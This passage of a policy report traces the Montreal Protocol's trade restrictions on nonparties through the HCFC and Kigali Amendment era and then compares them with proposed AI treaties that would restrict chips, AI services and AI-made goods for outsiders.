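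A suspension threatens large producers less than countries that must import CFCs. Russia could make its own, and the illegal CFC-11 in China apparently came from factories inside the country, so stopping China from importing it would have achieved nothing. A wider ban on Chinese chemicals would have hurt the many members that bought legal refrigerants from China.

The prospect of losing trade therefore probably did more to keep Russia in the treaty than to make it close the plants. Werksman expected the aid to outweigh the trade restrictions economically, and the order of events supports him, since production rose under the threat of suspension and stopped when the producers were about to receive compensation. Russia did restrict its exports after the 1995 decision, so Victor slightly overstated the case when he wrote in 1996 that the indicative list had not influenced any country's behaviour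 and never would.

Evidence from trade agreements also suggests that penalties are not the main reason members comply. The ozone clauses that Lundberg and colleagues studied worked whether or not the agreement's dispute procedure could enforce them. This is consistent with the behavior of countries that report honestly and benefit from cooperating, but it gives less reassurance about factories that hide their production from their own government.

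## Later chemicals: HCFC trade after 2004 and the Kigali Amendment on HFCs

Under Article 4(9), even a member of the Protocol counts as a nonparty for a chemical if it "has not agreed to be bound by the control measures in effect" for that chemical. The member can then lose its trade in the chemical.

This became a practical problem with HCFCs. Article 4 requires parties to ban HCFC imports from and exports to nonparties from 1 January 2004. The Beijing Amendment of 1999 introduced that ban, and many members had still not ratified the amendment in the summer of 2003. It was still before Congress in Brazil, and Turkey's parliament had approved it only in June.

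### Who counted as a nonparty for HCFCs

The parties had split the limits on HCFCs between two amendments. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 limited consumption and the Beijing Amendment limited production, so it was unclear whether a state that had ratified only the first had accepted the "control measures in effect". Governments disagreed in the comments collected in the Ozone Secretariat's *Informations communiquées par les Parties sur les incidences de l'entrée en vigueur* (2003):

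| Government | What a state had to ratify to keep trading in HCFCs |
| --- | --- |
| Brazil, Japan, South Korea | Copenhagen only |
| United States | Copenhagen if it only used HCFCs, both if it also made them |
| Argentina | Copenhagen to import, both to export HCFCs it made |
| European Community | Both |

South Korea argued that a limit on consumption already covers production, because consumption means production plus imports minus exports. But by that formula, a country that makes 100 tonnes and exports all of it has zero consumption, so the Copenhagen limit would not restrain it. The American interpretation dealt with this case. A state with no HCFC factory has no production to limit, so ratifying the Beijing Amendment would not change what it does.

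The European Community objected that any reading but its own would allow resale to countries the ban was supposed to cut off. Suppose one country has ratified both amendments, a second only Copenhagen, and a third neither. If the first may sell HCFCs to the second, the second can sell them on to the third.

Argentina thought it unfair to treat a state that had ratified one amendment like a state that had ratified neither. Sri Lanka pointed out that most developing countries had no laws to control trade with nonparties, so a strict rule might just increase illegal trade.

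The parties settled the matter by consensus in November 2003, less than two months before the ban was due. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/3*, a developed country had to ratify both amendments to count as a party, as the European Community had wanted. Developing countries would not count as nonparties until 2016, when their first HCFC limits were due. Until then, as Argentina had argued, no control measures were "in effect" for them.

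Developed countries that were late to ratify could also get more time. A state would count as a party until the end of the 2005 meeting if it had told the Secretariat by 31 March 2004 that it intended to ratify, and if it had certified that it was complying. Belgium, Poland and Portugal had still not ratified by the end of that meeting, although the European Community had proposed the strictest reading on behalf of its members and the countries about to join it. The parties exempted all three for roughly another year in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVII/3*, and did the same for Tajikistan in *Decision XVII/4*.

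### The deadline for developing countries

After the parties brought forward the developing countries' HCFC freeze from 2016 to 2013, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/9* moved the date of the trade ban accordingly. As the new date approached, Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua reported that they were still ratifying the Beijing Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/2* exempted them from the ban between 1 January 2013 and the end of that year's meeting, based on their data, although the Implementation Committee had not examined their cases for this purpose. Other developing countries had until 31 March to request the same exemption. After that, a state had to apply again each year.

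By 25 October 2013, 192 parties had ratified the Beijing Amendment, and the Ozone Secretariat urged the other five to ratify quickly to avoid trade sanctions (Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, *Decisions adopted by the Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties*, 2013). In March 2014 EPA listed Kazakhstan, Libya, Mauritania and Saudi Arabia as countries that had neither ratified it nor received an exemption. (EPA described all four as developing countries under Article 5, which is wrong for Kazakhstan.) By November only Mauritania had still not ratified (Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol, 2014).

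The ban seems to have worked here mainly as a deadline. An environment ministry could point a busy parliament to the date on which imports might stop, though some of the last states would probably have ratified around then anyway.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan could not use the later date for developing countries, because the Protocol classes it as a developed country. In 2010 it was the only developed member that had not ratified the Copenhagen Amendment. The parties noted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/17* that this "prevents Kazakhstan from trading" in ozone-depleting substances, particularly HCFCs, with other members. Kazakhstan ratified the Copenhagen Amendment in June 2011 but did not ratify the Beijing Amendment until September 2014.

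The ban applied to Kazakhstan for more than ten years but did not cut off its supply of HCFCs. South Korea's 55 tonnes of illegal HCFC exports in 2008 and 2009 probably went there, since the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/16* describes the buyer as a developed country outside the Copenhagen Amendment. Those exports were small compared with Kazakhstan's total consumption. In 2011 it consumed 90.75 weighted tonnes of HCFCs against a limit of 9.9, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/12*. If that was all HCFC-22, which has an ozone-depleting potential of 0.055, it came to about 1,650 tonnes of the chemical, so Kazakhstan must have been importing large quantities unless it was making its own.

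In 2013 the parties warned Kazakhstan that they might cut off its supply of HCFCs if it did not return to compliance. The threat was odd because Kazakhstan had still not ratified the Beijing Amendment, so the amendment's members should not have been selling it HCFCs anyway.

Kazakhstan's consumption fell after it joined the Beijing Amendment and agreed to a plan of action. The figures below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/13* and *Decision XXIX/14*.

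| Year | HCFC consumption, weighted tonnes | Treaty limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 90.75 | 9.9 |
| 2012 | 21.36 | 9.9 |
| 2013 | 83.32 | 9.9 |
| 2015 | 12.1 | 3.95 |
| 2016 | 5.0 | 3.95 |

Kazakhstan missed its targets for 2015 and 2016, but by 2016 its consumption was 94 per cent lower than in 2013. The parties accepted a slower plan that ended in 2025 and recorded that the Global Environment Facility had approved $5.7 million to help Kazakhstan comply. The prospect of legal trade may have helped persuade Kazakhstan to ratify, but the country made its cuts while it was a member with a plan, as Russia had.

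### Why governments added HFCs

HFCs contain no chlorine or bromine and do not destroy ozone, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. Legal Planet's *A Gift from the Montreal Protocol Parties to the Climate Convention* (2015) explains that they had no large-scale commercial use until the Protocol began to phase out CFCs. By 2015 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double in five to seven years. HFC-134a in car air conditioners made up about a quarter of that use.

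The treaty had therefore helped to create a climate problem. According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026), HFCs cancelled about a tenth of the Protocol's climate benefit from removing CFCs, which also warm the planet. The ozone treaty already dealt with the same manufacturers of refrigerators and air conditioners, and it had a fund, an import licensing system and a list of chemicals that the parties could extend. These were reasons to use it for HFCs, even though HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer and arguably belonged under the climate treaties.

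After eight years of negotiation, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. Full participation was expected to avoid about 0.4 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100. Because the amendment added HFCs to the treaty's lists, the parties can now tighten the limits on them by adjustment.

### Three timetables

Since HFCs have an ozone-depleting potential of zero, the treaty weights them by global warming potential, which compares the warming from a tonne of a gas with that from a tonne of carbon dioxide. One tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and one tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675. A country that switches from HFC-134a to HFC-32 can therefore roughly halve its counted consumption while using the same quantity of refrigerant.

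The Kigali Amendment calls for a "phase-down" of HFCs to 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline instead of zero. The schedule for developed countries is in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), and the two schedules for developing countries are in the Ozone Secretariat's current text of Article 5.

| | Developed countries | Most developing countries | Ten later developing countries |
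| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HFC years in the baseline | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Share of the HCFC baseline added | 15 per cent | 65 per cent | 65 per cent |
| First limit | 90 per cent, 2019 | 100 per cent, 2024 | 100 per cent, 2028 |
| Second | 60 per cent, 2024 | 90 per cent, 2029 | 90 per cent, 2032 |
| Third | 30 per cent, 2029 | 70 per cent, 2035 | 80 per cent, 2037 |
| Fourth | 20 per cent, 2034 | 50 per cent, 2040 | 70 per cent, 2042 |
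| Final | 15 per cent, 2036 | 20 per cent, 2045 | 15 per cent, 2047 |

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had a slightly easier start than other developed countries. Their first limit was 95 per cent in 2020, followed by 65 per cent in 2025.

The ten later countries are India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most are very hot, and they expected their use of air conditioning to grow for longer than in other developing countries. The original grace period went to any developing country below a set level of consumption per person, but the parties chose these ten by name in negotiations. Naming countries let the parties bring in reluctant governments without giving the same delay to China, the largest producer. In return, the ten accepted a slightly lower final limit.

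### How a baseline works

Suppose that a developing country with the 2024 freeze used an average of 20 units of HFCs in 2020–22 and has an HCFC baseline of 30, all weighted by warming potential. Its HFC baseline is

$$20 + 0.65 \times 30 = 39.5$$

Its limits are then as follows:

| Period | Share of the baseline | Yearly limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–28 | 100 per cent | 39.5 |
| 2029–34 | 90 per cent | 35.55 |
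| 2035–39 | 70 per cent | 27.65 |
| 2040–44 | 50 per cent | 19.75 |
| From 2045 | 20 per cent | 7.9 |

The country can nearly double its HFC use before the freeze affects it, and its limit does not fall below its original 20 units until 2040. The allowance for HCFCs is large because developing countries must give those up by 2030, and many users will switch to HFCs. Without the allowance, the country would have to freeze its HFC use while those users were switching. But a country that replaces its HCFCs with something harmless to the climate gets the same allowance, even though it does not need the extra HFCs.

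One of the ten later countries may use about 656 units of HFCs between 2028 and 2050, while a country with the same baseline and the earlier freeze may use about 537. The later country also has no HFC limit from 2024 to 2027.

The formula rewards growth during the baseline years, as the CFC formula did. For one of the ten later countries, each extra unit of average use in 2024–26 allows 16.6 more units by 2050, and the last of those years is about to end. The Ozone Secretariat reports that HFC production and consumption in developing countries as a whole began to fall in 2023, the first year after most of them had fixed their baselines. Some countries may have pushed up their use beforehand to get a higher allowance, or companies may have been preparing for the 2024 freeze, and we can't tell which from the totals.

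The pandemic had the opposite effect on some small countries, whose consumption was unusually low in 2020–22. The parties agreed to defer compliance cases that might have resulted, including Saint Lucia's.

### The high-temperature exemption

Some alternatives to HFCs work less well in extreme heat, and some are flammable, which matters more in large air conditioners. The parties therefore created a separate exemption for developing countries where the average peak temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year. It covers only certain kinds of air conditioner, whereas the later timetable covers every use of HFCs. A country using the exemption can delay the freeze and the first cuts for that equipment by an initial four years.

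No country had made full use of the exemption by the end of 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. One likely reason is that the baselines already leave a lot of room for HFC use. Another is that the Multilateral Fund does not pay to replace HFCs while they are exempt.

### A trade ban that starts in 2033

The Kigali Amendment changes Article 4 to require each party to ban HFC trade with nonparties "upon entry into force of this paragraph". That date is 1 January 2033, provided that at least seventy parties have ratified the amendment, and more than seventy did so long ago. The amendment's limits on HFCs took effect earlier, on 1 January 2019, after more than the required twenty ratifications.

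The late date avoids the confusion that arose over HCFCs. By 2033 every group of countries will have had limits in effect for at least five years, so nobody will have to decide whether a state can be a nonparty to limits that do not yet apply to it. The late date also made the amendment easier to accept for governments that were unsure how soon they could ratify.

A ban so far away puts little pressure on a government at first. In the earlier example, joining costs 3 and losing all trade with members costs 6. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a loss of 6 sixteen years away is worth only 2.75 today, less than the cost of joining. Now that the ban is six years away, the loss is worth about 4.5. But a government can wait until 2032, ratify just in time and lose no trade. The HCFC ratifications suggest that some will do this.

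The ban may affect companies sooner than governments. The owners of a chemical plant that opens in 2027 would expect to run it well beyond 2033, and they will want to know whether they can export. The threat is narrower than the one South Korea faced, because Article 4 provides for lists of products containing CFCs and some other chemicals, but not HFCs. A nonparty could therefore still sell air conditioners filled with HFCs to members.

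On 10 August 2026 Madagascar became the 174th party to ratify the Kigali Amendment, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications the previous November. About two dozen of the Protocol's 198 parties had still not ratified in August. The largest HFC producers, China, India, the United States and the European Union, have all ratified. Saudi Arabia, one of the last to accept the HCFC limits, has also done so recently.

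Nearly nine-tenths of the parties have joined more than six years before any country can lose trade by staying out. This suggests that the ban is not always necessary for wide membership. Developing countries could get money from the Fund, companies wanted to sell the next generation of refrigerants, and the generous baselines made joining easier. But these governments had learned from four earlier amendments that countries that stay out eventually lose trade, so the prospect of the ban may have influenced them.

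### The first HFC limits and the first suspension

Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023. China's environment ministry reported in September 2026 that since 2021 the country's HFC production had been 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent below its targets in total, and its use 759 million tonnes below. Xinhua's *中国超额完成《基加利修正案》阶段履约目标* (邹 and 高, 2026) attributes this to strict control of the total volume. Margins that large also suggest the limits were generous.

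The breaches so far are small. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) gives Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' consumption in 2024 as 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, against a limit of 25,280. That consumption equals about 32 tonnes of HFC-134a. The country first proposed to return to compliance by 2035, but the parties refused. It then cut imports so sharply that repair firms struggled to get refrigerant, met its limit in 2025, and now promises lasting compliance by 2027. Zambia seemed to be over its limit until officials found that they had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice. Tajikistan exceeded its limit in 2023 and 2024 and had not produced a plan by July 2026.

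The parties have been much tougher on North Korea over HCFCs. It had promised to return to compliance by 2023 but exceeded its targets in 2021 and 2023, and the treaty's limits in 2024. At their November 2025 meeting in Nairobi, the parties suspended all HCFC trade between North Korea and other members until North Korea complies. This was the first time they had used item C of their list of measures, which they had threatened to use against Russia in 1998 and several other countries since.

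North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable" and said its plan had depended on equipment and technical help that UN Security Council sanctions had blocked. The safeguards in Article 5 were meant for this situation, except that the obstacle was sanctions rather than a shortage of donors' money. The Committee asked for a summary of the sanctions to see what help was still possible.

The suspension probably had very little effect on North Korea. It makes its own HCFCs, no member had reported exporting any to it since 2021, and a few had reported small imports from it in 2025. The parties also risked little by imposing it, because hardly anyone traded with North Korea.

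They have also begun to deal with the lack of monitoring stations that made the illegal CFC-11 hard to trace. In 2026 the Fund's Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects on atmospheric monitoring and another $1.8 million to keep three planned stations running.

### American policy since 2025

The United States was late to join the Kigali Amendment. A federal court blocked the Obama administration's HFC rules in 2017, and thirteen states passed their own laws over the next three years. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which President Trump signed in 2020. The Senate approved the amendment in 2022.

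During Trump's second administration, Congress stopped American payments to the Multilateral Fund, historically a quarter of the Fund's revenue. According to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, published in April 2026, EPA had also reduced border enforcement and was expected to propose delaying parts of the AIM Act, possibly by up to ten years. A ten-year delay could put the United States over its limit in 2029, when the treaty lowers that limit from 60 to 30 per cent of the baseline.

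However, as of that April nobody in Congress had formally tried to repeal the AIM Act, and Trump had not begun to withdraw from the amendment. The United States still had a seat on the Fund's Executive Committee in 2026. Much of the industry supports the limits because it has invested in substitutes and wants to sell them abroad. States may also act again, since a five-year restriction on new state HFC rules ended in January 2026.

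*Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* also mentions fear of losing foreign markets as a reason for industry's support, and suggests that the treaty could restrict American trade if the United States fell far behind. That suggestion probably overstates the legal risk. The 2033 ban applies to nonparties, so if the United States missed its limits but remained a member, it could keep trading unless the other parties agreed to suspend it, which they have so far done only to North Korea. If the United States withdrew from the amendment, though, its chemical companies could not legally sell HFCs to any ratifying country from 2033 on, unless the parties found that the United States was complying anyway.

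## Proposed AI agreements that restrict trade with outsiders

This section compares three proposed AI agreements that, like the Protocol, would restrict trade with nonparties. Researchers, not governments, drafted them, so they are better evidence of which designs are possible than of what states would accept.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country regulates its AI companies to a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that failed the check. The plan would not cover military AI.

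*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses many of the same articles but puts the United States and China in charge. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group.

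| | Montreal Protocol | Certification plan, 2023 | Draft treaty, 2025 | US–China version, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it limits | Listed chemicals, in weighted tonnes | Large training runs, AI firms and data centres, through national licences | Training runs, by number of operations; groups of chips; some research | The same |
| What outsiders lose | Trade with members in the chemicals and some products | Sales of goods made with their AI; optionally, supplies of chips and models | Supplies of AI chips, chip-making equipment and, unless authorised, other advanced chips | The same |
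| What latecomers get | Later deadlines and money, if they are developing countries | Technical help | Access to chips | Access to chips |
| Who can tighten the limits | All parties, by consensus or a double majority | The new organisation; voting rule left open | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China together |
| What happens to a cheat | Usually a plan and aid; loss of trade in one case | Loss of certification, and so of trade | Inspections, loss of chips, sanctions, possibly attack | The same, but council measures need American and Chinese consent |

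### What the limits count

The Protocol weights each tonne of a chemical by the ozone it destroys. AI has no comparable unit of harm. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they count the arithmetic operations used in training, as the other two texts do.

Both 2025 texts would ban any training run of more than $10^{24}$ operations and require developers to get permission for anything above $10^{22}$. Further training of existing models could use no more than $10^{23}$. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was already in use and took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Trager and colleagues also suggest a threshold of $10^{24}$, but a company could exceed it with a licence from its own government.

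Inspectors cannot see operations from outside a building, so the 2025 texts also control chips. Their unit is the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. In realistic but favourable conditions an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 16 hidden chips would reach the banned level after

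$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about two years. They would reach $10^{22}$ in about a week.

A fixed limit would also become less strict each year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years a run of $10^{24}$ operations would achieve what had taken $9 \times 10^{24}$, and the agency would have to cut the limit to about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ to keep it equally strict. To slow this trend, both 2025 texts restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. The Protocol needed no such restriction because its members wanted companies to do more research on substitutes.

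### Refusing chips

Under both 2025 texts, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state outside the agreement. Members could sell outsiders other advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones and computers, only if the agency authorised and tracked the sale. This second restriction would worry many states that have no AI industry.

Members could easily buy AI chips from one another, but they would need specific approval to buy chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory could supply a country for many years after it left the agreement. The ozone negotiators did the opposite, banning trade in the chemicals with nonparties but only discouraging exports of the technology for making them.

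A few governments could probably enforce a chip ban, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. But China is building its own supply chain.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign the treaty as a state. If members treated it as an outsider, they would normally refuse to sell equipment to the chip factories they depend on. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material. This would resemble the Protocol's exemption for nonparties that complied with its rules.

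### Refusing AI services

A ban on selling chips to outsiders would not stop them from renting chips in a member's data centre or using a member's models over the internet. Scher and colleagues say that members could ban both if necessary.

Losing AI services would affect a state sooner than losing access to new chips, because a provider could close accounts in a day, while chips the state already owned would keep working. But a ban on services would be easier to get around. Developers have published the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of many models, and anyone with a copy can run them. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. Outsiders would therefore lose access to the newest models but could still use older ones.

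Members would have a reason to keep selling cloud services to outsiders. They would be monitoring the chips that outsiders rented, and an outsider that can rent chips has less need to build its own data centre. Cutting off these services would increase the pressure on outsiders to join, but it might also push their AI work to places that nobody inspects.

### Refusing goods made with AI

The 2023 plan would restrict what outsiders can sell. Suppose a company in an uncertified country uses a locally trained model to design a water pump. The finished pump contains no AI, and a customs officer could not tell it from one designed without AI. The ozone negotiators had the same problem with circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and in 1993 they decided that banning such goods was not feasible. Enforcement might be even harder for AI, because an inspector can find a factory's solvent tanks and deliveries,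 but a designer can use a model on a server in another country.

Trager and colleagues mention two approaches from other industries that could help. In forestry, auditors follow certified wood through every company that handles it. In aviation, the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short of international standards, so nobody has to inspect each aircraft. AI regulators could likewise assess countries instead of inspecting each pump. However, an airline clearly belongs to one country, while a pump made in a certified country might still have been designed with a model from an uncertified one.

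An optional part of the plan would help with this problem by requiring every certified country to write the same trade restrictions into its own law. Customs officers could then trust goods from certified countries and concentrate on the rest. The Protocol similarly required a nonparty that wanted an exemption to stop trading with other nonparties.

How much outsiders would lose depends on wording that the plan leaves unsettled. One version would ban goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, a second would admit AI products only if their whole supply chain is in certified countries, and in a third the restriction depends only on where the AI was trained. If the United States were certified, a software company in an uncertified country that built its product on an American model could still export it under the third version but not under the second. As more companies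 use AI for ordinary work, the first version could come close to a ban on everything an uncertified country makes with its own models.

Trager and colleagues think such restrictions are compatible with trade law at first sight, although they note that whether trade law covers AI at all is debatable. They rely partly on GATT's exception for measures that protect life and health, which might also have covered the ozone treaty's trade ban. They also cite the exception for essential security interests, which is easier to meet because it lets a government take action "which it considers necessary". But a government that blocked imports of water pumps on security grounds would have trouble convincing others that it was not protecting its own pump makers.

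### What latecomers would get

The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The 2025 texts give members 120 days from entry into force to register their large groups of chips and move them into declared facilities, with no later deadline for poorer countries. The drafters allow no extra time because they fear even a single superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares one built outside the treaty to a mass nuclear exchange, and one built by a member during a grace period would be just as dangerous.

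In one respect, latecomers would need extra time less than they did under the Protocol, whose limits were percentages of past use and so favoured heavy users. A ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ operations would be the same for every country, and at first it would restrict the leaders most. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. But a country with few chips would still have few, and their proposed agreement lets the council limit how many new chips the world makes each year.

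Neither 2025 text has anything like the Multilateral Fund. Members would pay for the agency under one text, and the council's members would under the other, but neither provides for compensating countries for the AI industry they give up. The treaty with the fifteen-member council invites voluntary contributions for safety research and training. A state that joined would mainly gain permission to own AI chips, subject to inspection.

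The 2023 plan offers small states more. The new organisation could inspect their companies, so they wouldn't have to pay for their own regulator, and it could send experts to help states that wanted to build one. The plan also calls for sharing safe AI technology. It has no fund for companies' costs either, but licensing would cost companies much less than a ban would.

### Who could tighten the limits

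Because AI changes so quickly, both 2025 texts would allow limits to change in days. The head of the agency could act alone to tighten the training limit if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year.

The larger of the two councils has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and nobody has a veto. It must seek consensus for 24 hours and can then decide by a simple majority of those voting. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended and all of them voted, six governments could change the global training limit. Amending the treaty itself would be much harder, because a single member could block the change.

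In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to any lasting change. Together they could amend the main text without anyone else's ratification. The paper defends this as realistic, because no agreement would work without those two countries and a small council can act quickly. The council could admit other members later. But a state such as Brazil would be accepting limits that two foreign governments could rewrite without its consent, whereas developing countries can block an adjustment under the Protocol.

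### Members that cheat or leave

The ozone parties were strict with outsiders and patient with members, whereas the AI proposals would treat the two much more alike. Under the 2023 plan, a country that stopped enforcing the standards would lose its certification and the right to trade freely in AI products. Members would apply this penalty under their own laws, without having to agree on it each time. Trager and colleagues warn that strong enforcement of this kind could unravel, because if one or two large markets left, others might follow. The ozone treaty has the same weakness in Barrett's model when membership is below the tipping point.

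In the 2025 texts, the council could respond to a breach by ordering more inspections, making a country hand over chips or calling for sanctions. The last resort is "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. A single member could take these actions against another member or an outsider if it had credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, and the council would review them afterwards.

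In the US–China version, the council acts only by consensus, and the text does not exclude an accused country from that consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The ozone parties dealt with this problem in 1995 by overruling Russia's lone objection, but a council of two cannot do that. Each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats.

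All of these penalties depend on detecting a breach. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, a certifying body could rely on more than governments' own reports, which failed to reveal the illegal CFC-11 in China.

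A country could leave either agreement proposed in 2025 with a year's notice, as with the Protocol. But during that year it would have to destroy or hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making equipment, and other states could still attack its data centres later if it tried to build superintelligence.

### National export controls

Governments already restrict trade in AI technology without a treaty. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that such American controls had recently covered dozens of countries. American law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, so a company may need a licence even if nothing leaves the country.

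China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The list exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

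The American chip rules restrict hardware, while the Chinese draft restricts technology and leaves most services open. Neither bans goods that foreigners make with AI.

### Penalties that joining would not end

A chip ban under a treaty may stop the same shipments as one imposed by a rival, but it gives the buyer a different incentive because the buyer can end it by joining. South Korea could end the threat to its trade by joining the Protocol. During the Cold War, Western governments jointly restricted exports of semiconductors and other technology to the Communist bloc, and there was no comparable limit that a Communist government could accept to end the restrictions. A control meant to keep a rival behind would fail if the rival could escape it by signing a treaty.

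The earlier example of a tipping point shows why this matters. Joining costs a state 3, and staying out costs it 6 times the share $s$ of states already in. Now suppose there is a chance $q$ that members would go on refusing to trade with the state after it joined. Joining then removes only part of the expected loss, and it pays when

$$6s(1-q) > 3, \quad \text{that is, when } s > \frac{1}{2(1-q)}$$

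If members are certain to keep their promise, the tipping point is one-half, as before. If there is a one-in-four chance that they will break it, the tipping point rises to two-thirds. Once the chance reaches one in two, joining is never worthwhile, however many states have joined, and the state would do better to spend its money on making its own chips.

None of the three proposals guarantees members access to AI technology. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying it but probably not sufficient, because governments have other reasons for their export controls. Under both 2025 texts, the agency would presume in favour of chip sales between members, but no member would have to lift its own controls on another. The Protocol never obliged anyone to sell CFCs either, but that mattered less because a member that one country refused to supply could usually buy from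 another. A country that lost access to Nvidia and TSMC would have few other suppliers.

Some of Scher and colleagues' advice could also increase the doubt. They present access to chips as a reason to join the agreement, but to prepare for it, they recommend keeping advanced chip development within a small group of countries. That would make a later ban easier to enforce, but it would also look to governments outside the group like an attempt to keep them behind.

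American policy may give China similar grounds for suspicion. In a newspaper comment piece, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) writes that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. If so, chip controls are for now a way to gain that lead, and China could not end them by offering to accept limits on its AI.

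## Whether AI resembles ozone

Writers on AI have used the ozone treaty as a model for several years. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan for a single international body to develop advanced AI while countries ban it elsewhere, cites the Protocol as its precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Protocol's success to scientific consensus on the risk, identifiable alternatives and help with costs, but cautions that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives competitors a more immediate advantage. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas complain that many proposals for AI institutions rely on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies" and neglect treaty design.

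Some of the analogies also get the history wrong. Most states joined the Montreal Protocol after 1987, and many of them needed the threat of trade bans, a grace period or a payment first. But the podcast Your Undivided Attention, which interviewed the ozone scientist Susan Solomon about lessons for AI, describes all 198 UN members coming together in Montreal in 1987.

### Who makes the chips

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a source that counted only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when concern about the ozone hole began. According to the law course notes *LAWS666*, CFC factories were few enough for governments to monitor their output.

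Even fewer companies make advanced AI chips, since most depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. TSMC makes both Nvidia's AI chips and the Google chips that compete with them. The buyers are also concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. In 1986, the United States accounted for only a third of CFC use.

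AI chips also go out of date quickly, which makes a ban on supplying them more severe. The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Suppose a country that makes no chips has 10 per cent of the world's total capacity when it loses its supply. If everyone else's total capacity grows at that rate, the country's share falls to about 4 per cent after one year and below 2 per cent after two.

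But the danger from an outsider depends on what it can do with its chips, not on its share of the total. Training becomes more efficient every year, so the same chips can do more. A refrigerator owner who lost access to CFCs could not make the old gas go further in this way. The ban would therefore protect the members' lead better than it would protect them from harm. China, the country the ban would matter most to, is also building its own supply chain.

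### What a treaty could measure

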